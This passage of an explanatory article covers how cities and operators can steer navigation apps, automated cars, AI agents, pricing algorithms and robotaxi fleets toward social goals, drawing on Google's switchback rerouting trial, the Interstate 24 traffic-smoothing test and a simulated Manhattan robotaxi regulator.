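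The effect on the roads that receive diverted traffic is also uncertain. Arora and Kreidieh write that outlying roads maintained higher average speeds even where they absorbed more cars, but give no separate figure for those roads. They also don't report noise or crashes, which are the main complaints of people who live on such roads.

Google ran this trial on its own product, and its own engineers described the result as a benefit to "all road users". The team included outsiders such as Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, and a scientific journal published the results. A city that wants to rely on the findings should still check them against data from its own road sensors.

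### Why the trial switched whole cities on and off

Technology companies usually test a change by giving it to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest. On a congested road this method can give the wrong answer, because both groups drive in the same traffic.

Suppose 100 drivers use a freeway route that takes 30 minutes. A new router sends one in ten of its users to a side route that also takes 30 minutes, and each car that leaves the freeway shortens the freeway trip by 0.1 minutes.

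| Who gets the new router | Average trip with it (minutes) | Average trip without it (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 30 |
| A random half | 29.55 | 29.5 |
| Everyone | 29.1 | – |

Giving the new router to every driver shortens the average trip by 54 seconds, but a test on a random half of them would show the router making trips three seconds longer. The test is misleading because the drivers without the new router benefit from the emptier freeway as much as anyone, and none of them has to leave it.

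*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in internet traffic. Early in the pandemic, streaming services lowered the data rate of their videos to relieve busy networks, and records from that time showed that this worked. But when the researchers tested the same measure on a random share of Netflix's traffic, it seemed to make things slightly worse. The restricted videos had 5% lower throughput and 5% longer delays than the unrestricted videos, which had taken up the freed capacity.

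In a laboratory test, researchers had ten applications share one network link. Those that opened two connections always got twice the throughput of those that opened one. When all ten opened two, they got the same throughput as when all ten opened one, and more data had to be resent. Testing two connections on a random share of the applications would therefore have made the change look beneficial, although it helps none of them when all adopt it.

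The relevant comparison is between everyone having the new program and nobody having it. A switchback experiment approximates this comparison by turning the program on and off for the whole system in alternating periods. On days when Google's new routes were on, every driver in the city experienced the resulting traffic, whether or not they used the app, so the researchers could compare it with traffic on days when the routes were off. Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to simulate the results of a switchback experiment and found that this design removed much of the bias.

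Switchback experiments expose everyone to an untested change while it is on. They also measure only effects that appear and disappear quickly. Few commuters will notice and change their habits if a highway is a little faster every other day, but if it became faster every day, some drivers who now avoid it would come back and take up part of the space. The benefit measured in Google's trial is therefore probably larger than the lasting benefit.

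Bayen told SFGate that the researchers worked "at the margin" because, if the gains were large enough to notice, more people would drive and the gains would vanish. A longer test could switch the routes on for several months in some cities and leave them off in others, though it would need more cities to give equally precise results.

### Smoothing traffic on Interstate 24

A fleet operator can also change how its cars drive instead of where they go. On a busy highway, small differences in how people brake and accelerate can grow into stop-and-go waves, which waste fuel even when nothing is blocking the road. A car that leaves more space ahead and holds a steadier speed can absorb a wave before it reaches the cars behind.

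In an early experiment, one automated car drove around a closed ring with 20 human drivers, and the researchers measured fuel use in every car. The overview *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that fuel use fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. But no car can enter, leave or overtake on such a ring, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a highway.

The CIRCLES project tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, aiming to make highway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a 4.2-mile stretch of the road where 276 cameras on tall poles track nearly every vehicle. The researchers put 100 automated cars into ordinary traffic there, in what was then the largest test of its kind.

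The project used two kinds of controller to drive the cars. Engineers designed some by hand, writing a rule that turns the gap and speeds into a target speed. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* covers this kind and shows one automated car driving through the waves on Interstate 24. Other controllers were learned: engineers chose a reward, and a program found the rule by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes the learned controllers in the 100-car test, including how the team shaped the reward.

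The learned controllers had to train in simulation because nobody would let a program learn by trial and error on a public highway. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller trained on recorded trips from the same highway and reports notable fuel savings even when few of the cars are automated. In simulation, the other cars follow a model of human driving, but real drivers may cut into the gap an automated car leaves.

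The field result is less certain than the ring result. According to brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, the tests suggest energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars, not across the whole highway. The researchers relied heavily on models that estimate energy use from a vehicle's movement. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) compares such models with measurements of real cars on a test stand, which makes the conversion from movement to fuel use more trustworthy but doesn't show how the same traffic would have moved without the 100 controlled cars.

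The operator of a car that smooths traffic gives up very little. The car is behind the same queue whether it creeps forward steadily or stops and starts, so it arrives at about the same time, and driving steadily uses less fuel. A passenger may dislike watching other cars pull in ahead, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than a longer route. Smoothing needs only basic sensors and works with ordinary adaptive cruise control, so carmakers could add it to cars people already own.

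### Instructing language-model agents

An operator cannot look up how much weight a language model gives to other people's time. The operator can write "avoid adding to congestion" in the instructions, but has to run the agents to find out how much that changes their behavior.

A recommendation can have the opposite of the effect the operator wants. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), groups of AI agents repeatedly chose between two roads. Some received plain numbers about traffic, and others received an advisory that recommended one road and included a warning. When the researchers replaced the numbers with the advisory after 30 rounds, every agent in every run took the other road in the next round, and the trip took 100 minutes. It still averaged 91–96 minutes in the last 15 rounds.

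Replacing the advisory with plain numbers eventually worked better. At first, 96–100% of the agents rushed to the road that had been almost empty, making it as congested as the other had been. The swings then shrank, and the trip time settled at 67–74 minutes. The researchers replaced the whole advisory at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the warning alone.

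An agent that expects everyone else to follow a recommendation has a reason to ignore it. Agents that run on the same model tend to reason the same way, so they all end up on the other road. People in the same situation took the less crowded road, so a message that works for human drivers can fail for AI agents. An operator has to test instructions on a whole group of agents, for the same reason that Google switched whole cities.

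### Changing the goal of pricing software

With pricing software, the useful change may be to remove something from the objective. In the earlier two-seller example, software that maximizes both sellers' joint profit charges 1, while competing sellers charge 0.667. Suppose a regulator made the vendor subtract buyers' losses, multiplied by a weight $w$, from the joint profit. The software would then charge

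$$p = \frac{1 - w}{1 - 0.5w}$$

A social weight of 0.1 lowers the price only to 0.947. The vendor would need a weight of 0.5 to get back to the competitive price. It could reach the same price with no social weight by maximizing each client's own profit and ignoring what the other client earns.

Separate objectives are not always enough. The algorithms in experiments by Calvano and colleagues had them and still learned to keep prices high. Giving less weight to future profit prevented most of this, but an algorithm that ignores the future may also handle other decisions badly, such as what rent to ask of a tenant who will stay for several years.

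The evidence for changing instructions is weaker. Prices were lower when Fish and colleagues' prompt mentioned the benefit of undercutting a competitor, and when Keppo and colleagues had one of two agents focus on immediate profit, but prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases.

Sellers also have a reason not to make such changes. In the two-seller example, going from a price of 1 to the competitive price costs each seller 11% of its profit. A seller who wants to avoid breaking antitrust law might accept that loss, but most would need a rule or the threat of a lawsuit.

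### Losing users to a rival

Navigation apps face a milder version of the same problem. If one app sends some of its users on slower routes for the good of everyone, a rival can advertise that it always finds the fastest route. The first app then loses users, and traffic returns to its earlier pattern.

How serious this is depends on how often the app diverts drivers and how much time each diversion adds. Suppose a commuter makes 500 half-hour trips a year. If the app diverts 2% of them and each diversion adds 30 seconds, the commuter loses five minutes a year. If the affected roads make up a fifth of every trip and become 0.35% faster, the commuter gains about ten minutes. Someone with a rival app gains the same ten minutes and loses nothing. The rival app is better for its user by five minutes a year, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

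Diversions aren't spread evenly, so a person who crosses a targeted bottleneck every morning might get the slower route far more often than the average of 2% of the time. The app could rotate the slower route among its users so that nobody gets it every day. Çolak and colleagues suggest incentives to compensate drivers who give up time.

An operator loses almost nothing by sending a driver on an alternative route that takes only slightly longer than the fastest one. Such alternatives are common on congested roads because drivers have already filled up the faster routes, and Google chose cases like these. The loss grows quickly as the difference in travel time increases, and no app could keep a user whom it regularly sent on a trip 29 minutes longer than necessary.

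A large app also recovers part of the loss. Battifarano and Qian estimate that about 55% of American drivers use an app that Google owns, so roughly half of the time saved by other drivers goes to Google's own users. If an app had only 2% of drivers, nearly all of the time saved would go to people who don't use it.

A robotaxi operator loses least by diverting empty cars, because they have no passengers who might complain. At the $1.98 an hour that Millard-Ball calculated for a slowly moving electric car, a two-minute detour costs about 7 cents to run. The operator also loses two minutes in which the car could have been closer to its next rider. That loss is small at quiet hours and larger at rush hour, when the detour would help other drivers most. An operator acting alone would probably accept detours at quiet hours and avoid many of those at rush hour.

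The objection is much weaker if every operator has to give the same weight to the costs to other drivers. A rival then can't win users by ignoring those costs, although people who know the roads can still ignore their app.

### Who chooses the weight

In the ten-city trial, the researchers decided which roads should lose traffic and how strongly to discourage drivers from using them. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed city authorities or the drivers it rerouted. The changes were small, and the company routinely adjusts its routes without asking anyone. But this trial deliberately gave some users a route that was not the best one for them, and a driver who asks an app for directions would normally assume the app is offering the best one.

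A larger version would involve choices that engineers have no special authority to make. A weight of 0.1 on other people's time achieves much of the saving and places little burden on any one driver, while a weight of 1 saves more time but burdens some drivers much more. Someone also has to decide whether a minute of a bus passenger's time counts as much as a minute of a driver's, and how many minutes of travel time justify sending 300 more cars an hour past somebody's house. Korinek and Balwit would leave such questions to governance.

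City governments are better placed to answer these questions, since people on the streets that lose traffic and on those that gain it can all vote. A city could set and publish an extra cost $k_e$ for each road and hour, which apps could add to their travel times. The European project SOCRATES 2.0 set out to try something similar around Amsterdam. According to *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, it brought public and private organizations together to plan route guidance for the whole network, but had no findings to report at the time of the review.

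## How a profit-seeking fleet adapts to penalties

A city that can't rewrite an operator's objective can still change how much the operator earns by pursuing it, for example through fines for high fares or for neglecting a district. A difference reward works similarly, but the engineer who builds one into a fleet's software can see the fleet's costs, while a regulator usually has to guess them.

### When a limit works better than a charge

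If a city knew exactly how much profit an operator loses by keeping a car off a crowded road, a charge and a limit could produce the same number of cars. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), compared the two when the regulator is unsure of that cost. Rearranged, his formula for the average advantage of a charge over a limit is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2b^2}\,(b - h)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how uncertain the regulator is about the profit from one more car. Each car the operator adds lowers the next car's profit by $b$ and raises its harm by $h$. A charge is better than a limit if $b$ is larger than $h$, and worse if $b$ is smaller.

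On the 10-minute road from the planners' formula, which has a capacity of 1,000 cars an hour, one more car at capacity causes $2 of delay if people's time is worth $20 an hour. This rises by about 80 cents for every 100 additional cars. Suppose a robotaxi operator sends 200 of the cars, and all the delay they cause falls on other people. When the operator is sending 200 cars, one more earns it $2 on average, and this falls by 40 cents for every 100 it adds. Each car earns 40 cents more than average on busy evenings and 40 cents less on slow ones, but the city can't adjust its rule from one evening to the next.

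| Fleet cars per hour | Slow evening | Busy evening |
|---|---|---|
| Best number | 167 | 233 |
| With a $2 charge | 100 | 300 |
| With a limit of 200 | 200 | 200 |

The charge misses the best number of cars by 67, and the limit misses it by 33. The average loss is about $27 an hour with the charge and $7 with the limit. But at 70% of capacity, the harm from one more car rises by only 27 cents for every 100 extra cars, and the charge does better by about $6 an hour. This suggests using a charge for most of the day and a limit when the road is nearly full.

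Uncertainty about the harm affects the formula only if the harm is correlated with the operator's profit, as it probably is on city streets. If the busy evenings are concert nights, private cars fill the road too. Suppose each fleet car causes 40 cents more delay than average on those evenings and 40 cents less on slow ones. The best number of fleet cars is now 200 every evening, so a limit of 200 is exactly right, while the charge is always off by 100 cars.

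The case for a charge over fixed limits is stronger when there are several operators whose costs vary independently. A charge keeps the most valuable trips on the road, whichever operator runs them, while a fixed limit for each operator can't shift road space from one to another.

Operators can also change their costs in response to the rule. According to *Prices vs. quantities with endogenous cost structure*, firms facing a price choose a cost structure that exaggerates swings in output, which weakens the case for charges. A robotaxi company, for example, might keep spare cars ready for busy evenings. If the profit from one more car then fell by only 20 cents for every 100 additional cars, the fleet could swing between 0 and 400 cars an hour under the $2 charge.

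Hill (2024) points out in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* that Weitzman's comparison assumes the regulator can assign probabilities to these costs. A city with its first robotaxi service may have little basis for doing so.

The theory comes from cases like pollution, but congestion differs because drivers themselves suffer from it. *Tolls vs tradable permits for managing travel on a bimodal congested network* (Lindsey, de Palma and Rezaeinia, 2022) compares a fixed toll with a fixed number of permits for driving downtown. In one example, the main road loses a quarter of its capacity on one day in ten. The delay itself discourages drivers, so the best toll barely changes, from $2.85 to $2.74, but the best number of permits falls from 3,070 to 2,718. Keeping the toll fixed costs travelers less than $1 a day on average, compared with $32 for keeping the number of permits fixed.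 Both losses are small compared with the savings from either kind of regulation, which are about $2,900.

The toll did better than permits in most of Lindsey and colleagues' examples. But they also cite work by Seshadri and colleagues in which permits did better when delay rose steeply with traffic and demand was high and varied a lot from day to day. The nearly full road has these conditions, so permits remain plausible at rush hour. Still, having either a toll or permits seems to matter more than which one is used.

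Weitzman adds that the choice hardly matters if the regulator can keep adjusting the rule and the operator responds at once. A robotaxi fleet comes closer to this than most industries, because its program can respond within minutes.

### A simulated operator in Manhattan

*Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robotaxi company under fixed penalties and under penalties that a regulator adjusts every hour. The company runs 850 cars in 12 districts of southern Manhattan from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. Demand, usual fares and driving times come from taxi records for a day in September 2013. Travelers choose between a robotaxi and public transport based on time and price, and switch to public transport if they wait more than six minutes for a car.

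Every three minutes, the operator sets a fare level for each district, up to twice the usual fare, and decides how to distribute its idle cars. It learns by trial and error, repeating the afternoon 20,000 times. In simplified notation, the reward in each period is

$$\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,(p_{ij} - c_{ij}) - \sum_{i,j} y_{ij}\,c_{ij} - \Pi$$

For each pair of districts $i$ and $j$, $x_{ij}$ is the number of rides, $p_{ij}$ the fare, $c_{ij}$ the cost of the drive and $y_{ij}$ the number of empty cars the operator moves. $\Pi$ is the penalty. In the simulation, driving times don't depend on how many robotaxis are on the road, so it tests penalties for overcharging and poor service but not for congestion.

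The price penalty applies when a fare exceeds 120% of the usual one:

$$\Pi_{\text{price}} = \phi \sum_i d_i \max(f_i - 1.2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of travelers who receive an offer in district $i$, $f_i$ is the fare as a multiple of the usual fare, and $\phi$ is the penalty level. If $\phi$ is $10, the operator owes $3 for each ride it offers at 150% of the usual fare, whether or not the traveler accepts. Ride-hailing companies in Chicago passed a tax on to their riders, but an operator that raised its fares to recover this penalty would owe more.

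| Penalty level | Travelers offered excessive fares | Operator's profit after penalties | Riders carried | Riders who gave up waiting | Share choosing a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | $129,500 | 16,157 | 309 | 73% |
| $1 | 17% | $128,700 | 16,374 | 379 | 75% |
| $5 | 6% | $127,000 | 16,652 | 601 | 77% |
| $10 | 1% | $126,500 | 16,609 | 667 | 77% |

At the highest penalty level, the operator almost stopped charging excessive fares and paid only $28 in penalties all afternoon. Its profit fell by 2.3%, while travelers gained the equivalent of $6,700 in lower fares and changes in travel time.

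Some travelers lost out, however. From 7 p.m. the cars were busy about 97% of the time even without a penalty, and high fares had been rationing them. With lower fares, more people asked for a car and then gave up waiting, often in places where travelers were already badly off. The simulation probably understates this problem. It matches riders only with cars in their own district, so it can't produce the long pickup drives of a "wild goose chase".

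The simulated operator also overreacted to weak penalties. Under the $1 or $5 penalty, an operator trained without penalties earned slightly more than one trained with that penalty. Kügler and colleagues suspect that large fines early in training, when the program was still trying fares almost at random, made it too cautious. A company that calculates its best response might therefore comply less with a small penalty than the table suggests. Under the $10 penalty, the operator trained with the penalty did better, so the result for strong penalties looks more reliable.

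### Penalties that change every hour

The service penalty applies when the fleet carries less than 60% of the travelers in a district:

$$\Pi_{\text{service}} = \sum_i \phi_i \max(0.6 - s_i,\ 0)$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of travelers in district $i$ whom the fleet serves. At the maximum level of $200, a district with 40% service costs the operator $40 every three minutes. Under the adaptive version, a second learning program plays the regulator and sets $\phi_i$ for each district once an hour. Its reward is

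$$-\sum_t \sum_i \left(\frac{g_{i,t}}{0.6} + \lambda\,\frac{\phi_{i,t}}{200}\right)$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is how far district $i$ falls below 60% in period $t$. The second term makes the regulator look for the smallest penalty that works, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it dislikes high penalties. The term counts penalty levels instead of payments because an operator that complies pays nothing, however high the penalty is.

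| Weight on penalty levels ($\lambda$) | Regulator's score, adaptive penalties | Score, fixed penalty with the same average | Score, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −184 | −184 | −164 |
| 0.1 | −124 | −147 | −164 |
| 0.05 | −119 | −133 | −164 |
| 0.01 | −96 | −98 | −164 |

Adaptive penalties improved the score by 15.6% at a weight of 0.1 and by 10.5% at 0.05. Rescoring the results shows that they also beat every other fixed penalty in the study at these weights. But at a weight of 1 the regulator did best by imposing no penalty, and at 0.01 a fixed penalty of $200 scored −95, slightly better than the adaptive one.

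The comparison somewhat favors adaptive penalties because of how Kügler and colleagues chose which trained programs to test. They chose the operator that had earned the most when penalties were fixed, but the pair of programs with the best regulator score when penalties were adaptive.

Even the strongest penalties left gaps in service. Counting each district in each period as one case, service was below 60% in 26% of cases without penalties and in 16% with the $200 penalty. In the afternoon, the operator could lower fares and send idle cars to neglected districts. In the evening, it had hardly any idle cars, so sending a car to one district meant taking it from another. Higher penalties achieved little then, and the regulator learned to set its lowest ones in the evening. Similarly, in Weitzman's theory, a producer at full capacity makes about the same amount whether it is regulated by price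 or by quantity.

Raising the target from 70% to 80% more than doubled the operator's penalties but did not increase the number of riders it carried.

### What the service rate counts

The service rate is the number of people the robotaxis carry divided by the number of all travelers in a district, including those who take public transport. Suppose 100 people want to travel, 60 of them would take a robotaxi at the usual fare, and the operator has sent enough cars for 30. If the rate counted only people who ask for a robotaxi, it would be 50%, and the operator could raise it to 100% by charging so much that only 30 people still asked. When the rate counts all 100 travelers, it is 30% at either fare, so the operator has to carry more people to improve it.

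This closes the kind of loophole that New York's companies used when they locked drivers out to raise their utilization rate, but it also lets the operator meet its target by taking riders from public transport. In a district with a fast subway line, 60% may be more robotaxi travel than a city wants.

The regulator also has to know how many people want to travel, including those who never open the app. The simulation sets this number at the day's taxi trips plus 20%, to represent people who might switch from public transport. A real city would have to estimate it, and the operator would have a reason to argue for a low estimate.

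### How one correction can enlarge another harm

The price penalty also moved travelers from public transport to robotaxis. With the $10 penalty, about 800 more people chose a robotaxi than with no penalty, and the fleet carried about 450 more. If each of those 450 extra trips took four miles of driving, including empty miles, they would add about 1,800 miles to Manhattan's streets in six hours.

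A rough calculation suggests that the penalty would still be worthwhile. Travelers gained $6,700 and the operator lost $3,000, for an apparent net gain of $3,700. At 50 cents a mile, the rate for a road at capacity in the planners' formula, the 1,800 miles would cause $900 of delay. The transit agency would also lose about $1,100 in fares at $2.50 each. That would leave about $1,700, a little under half of the apparent gain. The actual delay might be smaller, because most of the extra rides took place in the afternoon, before the fleet was full.

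A service target can also conflict with a cap on fleet size. In the simulation, at a weight of 0.1, increasing the fleet from 850 to 1,250 cars cut the share of cases below the target from 19% to 9%. It also raised the share of travelers choosing robotaxis from 76% to 84%, and the cars were in use only about half the time. A city that capped the fleet at 850 and fined the operator for poor service at rush hour would collect fines but see little improvement in service.

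### Why the right fare depends on the toll

Low fares can make traffic worse. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) models commuters who pass through one bottleneck on their way downtown, either in their own cars or in shared driverless cars. The shared cars can follow one another more closely, so each uses less of the bottleneck's capacity. Their passengers can also work or rest, so they mind queuing less.

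The second effect can raise the social cost, which is commuters' total cost minus the operator's profit. People who don't mind queuing travel at the most popular times and lengthen the queue for one another. If shared cars save only a little road space, adding more of them eventually costs more than it saves. Without a congestion toll, a higher fare then works like a corrective charge by discouraging some of these trips.

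Suppose a shared car uses 90% as much of a road bottleneck's capacity as a private car, and its passengers mind queuing half as much as drivers do. In a large enough city, an unregulated monopoly's fare leads to a lower social cost than a fare set at either the average cost or the cost of one more ride. If the city has an ideal toll that varies by time of day, the best fare is the cost of one more ride. A penalty on high fares might therefore help in a city with a good congestion charge but do harm in a city without one.

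The model leaves out empty driving. A shared car that drives empty to each pickup may use more road space per passenger than a private car, even if it follows other cars closely. This possibility strengthens the case for a toll.

The timing of regulation matters too. Suppose a service has fixed costs of $10,000 a day and each ride costs another $5. If the city requires the fare to equal the average cost per ride, the fare is $15 at 1,000 rides a day and $7 at 5,000. A city that imposes this rule while the service is small may keep the fare too high for it to grow. Satsukawa and Takayama suggest leaving fares unregulated at first and introducing the rule once the operator has built up its ridership.

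Widening the road can then make everyone's commute cost more than before. Some riders return to their own cars, and the remaining riders have to share the fixed costs, so the fare rises and more of them leave.

### Paying operators to cooperate

A city could also offer rewards. Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, calculated what it would cost to get a robotaxi operator and a transit agency to follow a plan that keeps the total cost to society low. The plan covers fares, routes, empty trips and train frequencies. In their model, robotaxis slow other traffic.

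The city pays each operator what it could gain by abandoning the plan while the other followed it. If the robotaxi company would earn $100,000 under the plan but could earn $112,000 by setting its own fares and routes, the city pays it $12,000. An operator that breaks the agreement gets no payment, so the city has no fines to collect.

In a model of Manhattan, social cost was 6–7% higher in light traffic and 34% higher in heavy traffic when a robotaxi operator and a transit agency followed their own interests instead of a common plan. The payments needed to make them follow the plan were largest when traffic was very light or very heavy. On empty roads, the robotaxi operator wanted to charge more than the plan allowed. On crowded roads, it wanted more riders than the plan allowed because it ignored the delay its cars caused others. The transit agency wanted to run too many trains when roads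 were empty and too few when they were crowded.

The method requires the city to know what each operator could earn on its own. If a company convinced the city it could earn $120,000 instead of $112,000, it would get $8,000 more. Li and colleagues assume that the city knows the operators' objectives and can verify what they do, for example from vehicle records and train schedules. They leave cases where the city has less information to later work.

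### Real companies and simulated ones

The simulated Manhattan operator maximizes its profit over a single afternoon. A real company may accept losses for years to win riders from its competitors, and a fine of 2% of its profit might not change its plans. It might also comply with a costly rule to get the city's permission to expand. A simulation can show how a program responds to a given objective without showing which objective a company has.

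Companies can also withhold or distort data. Weitzman notes that producers have an incentive to misstate their costs while a regulator is planning a rule, but they can't hide the facts once the rule is in force if the regulator can monitor results accurately. In the simulation, the regulator always receives correct service rates, but after New York's lockouts, a real regulator can't assume it will.

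An adaptive penalty gives companies another incentive to mislead the regulator. If the regulator lowers penalties that don't seem to work, a company can gain by responding less than it otherwise would for a few months. The simulated operator couldn't plan this because each run lasts only six hours.

Real companies also lobby. Weitzman warned that an agency that can adjust prices might be more flexible than a legislature that sets quantities, but also more likely to give in to special interests. In Kügler and colleagues' model, a company that lobbied would care most about the weight $\lambda$. The regulator does best with moderate penalties that it keeps adjusting when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and by leaving the company alone when $\lambda$ is 1.

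Kügler and colleagues also leave competition between fleets to future research. Competition might keep fares down without a penalty, but it would complicate the service target. If two companies each carry 40% of a district's travelers, both miss a 60% target even though together they serve 80%. If the city instead counts their combined share, each company can leave the unprofitable districts to the other.
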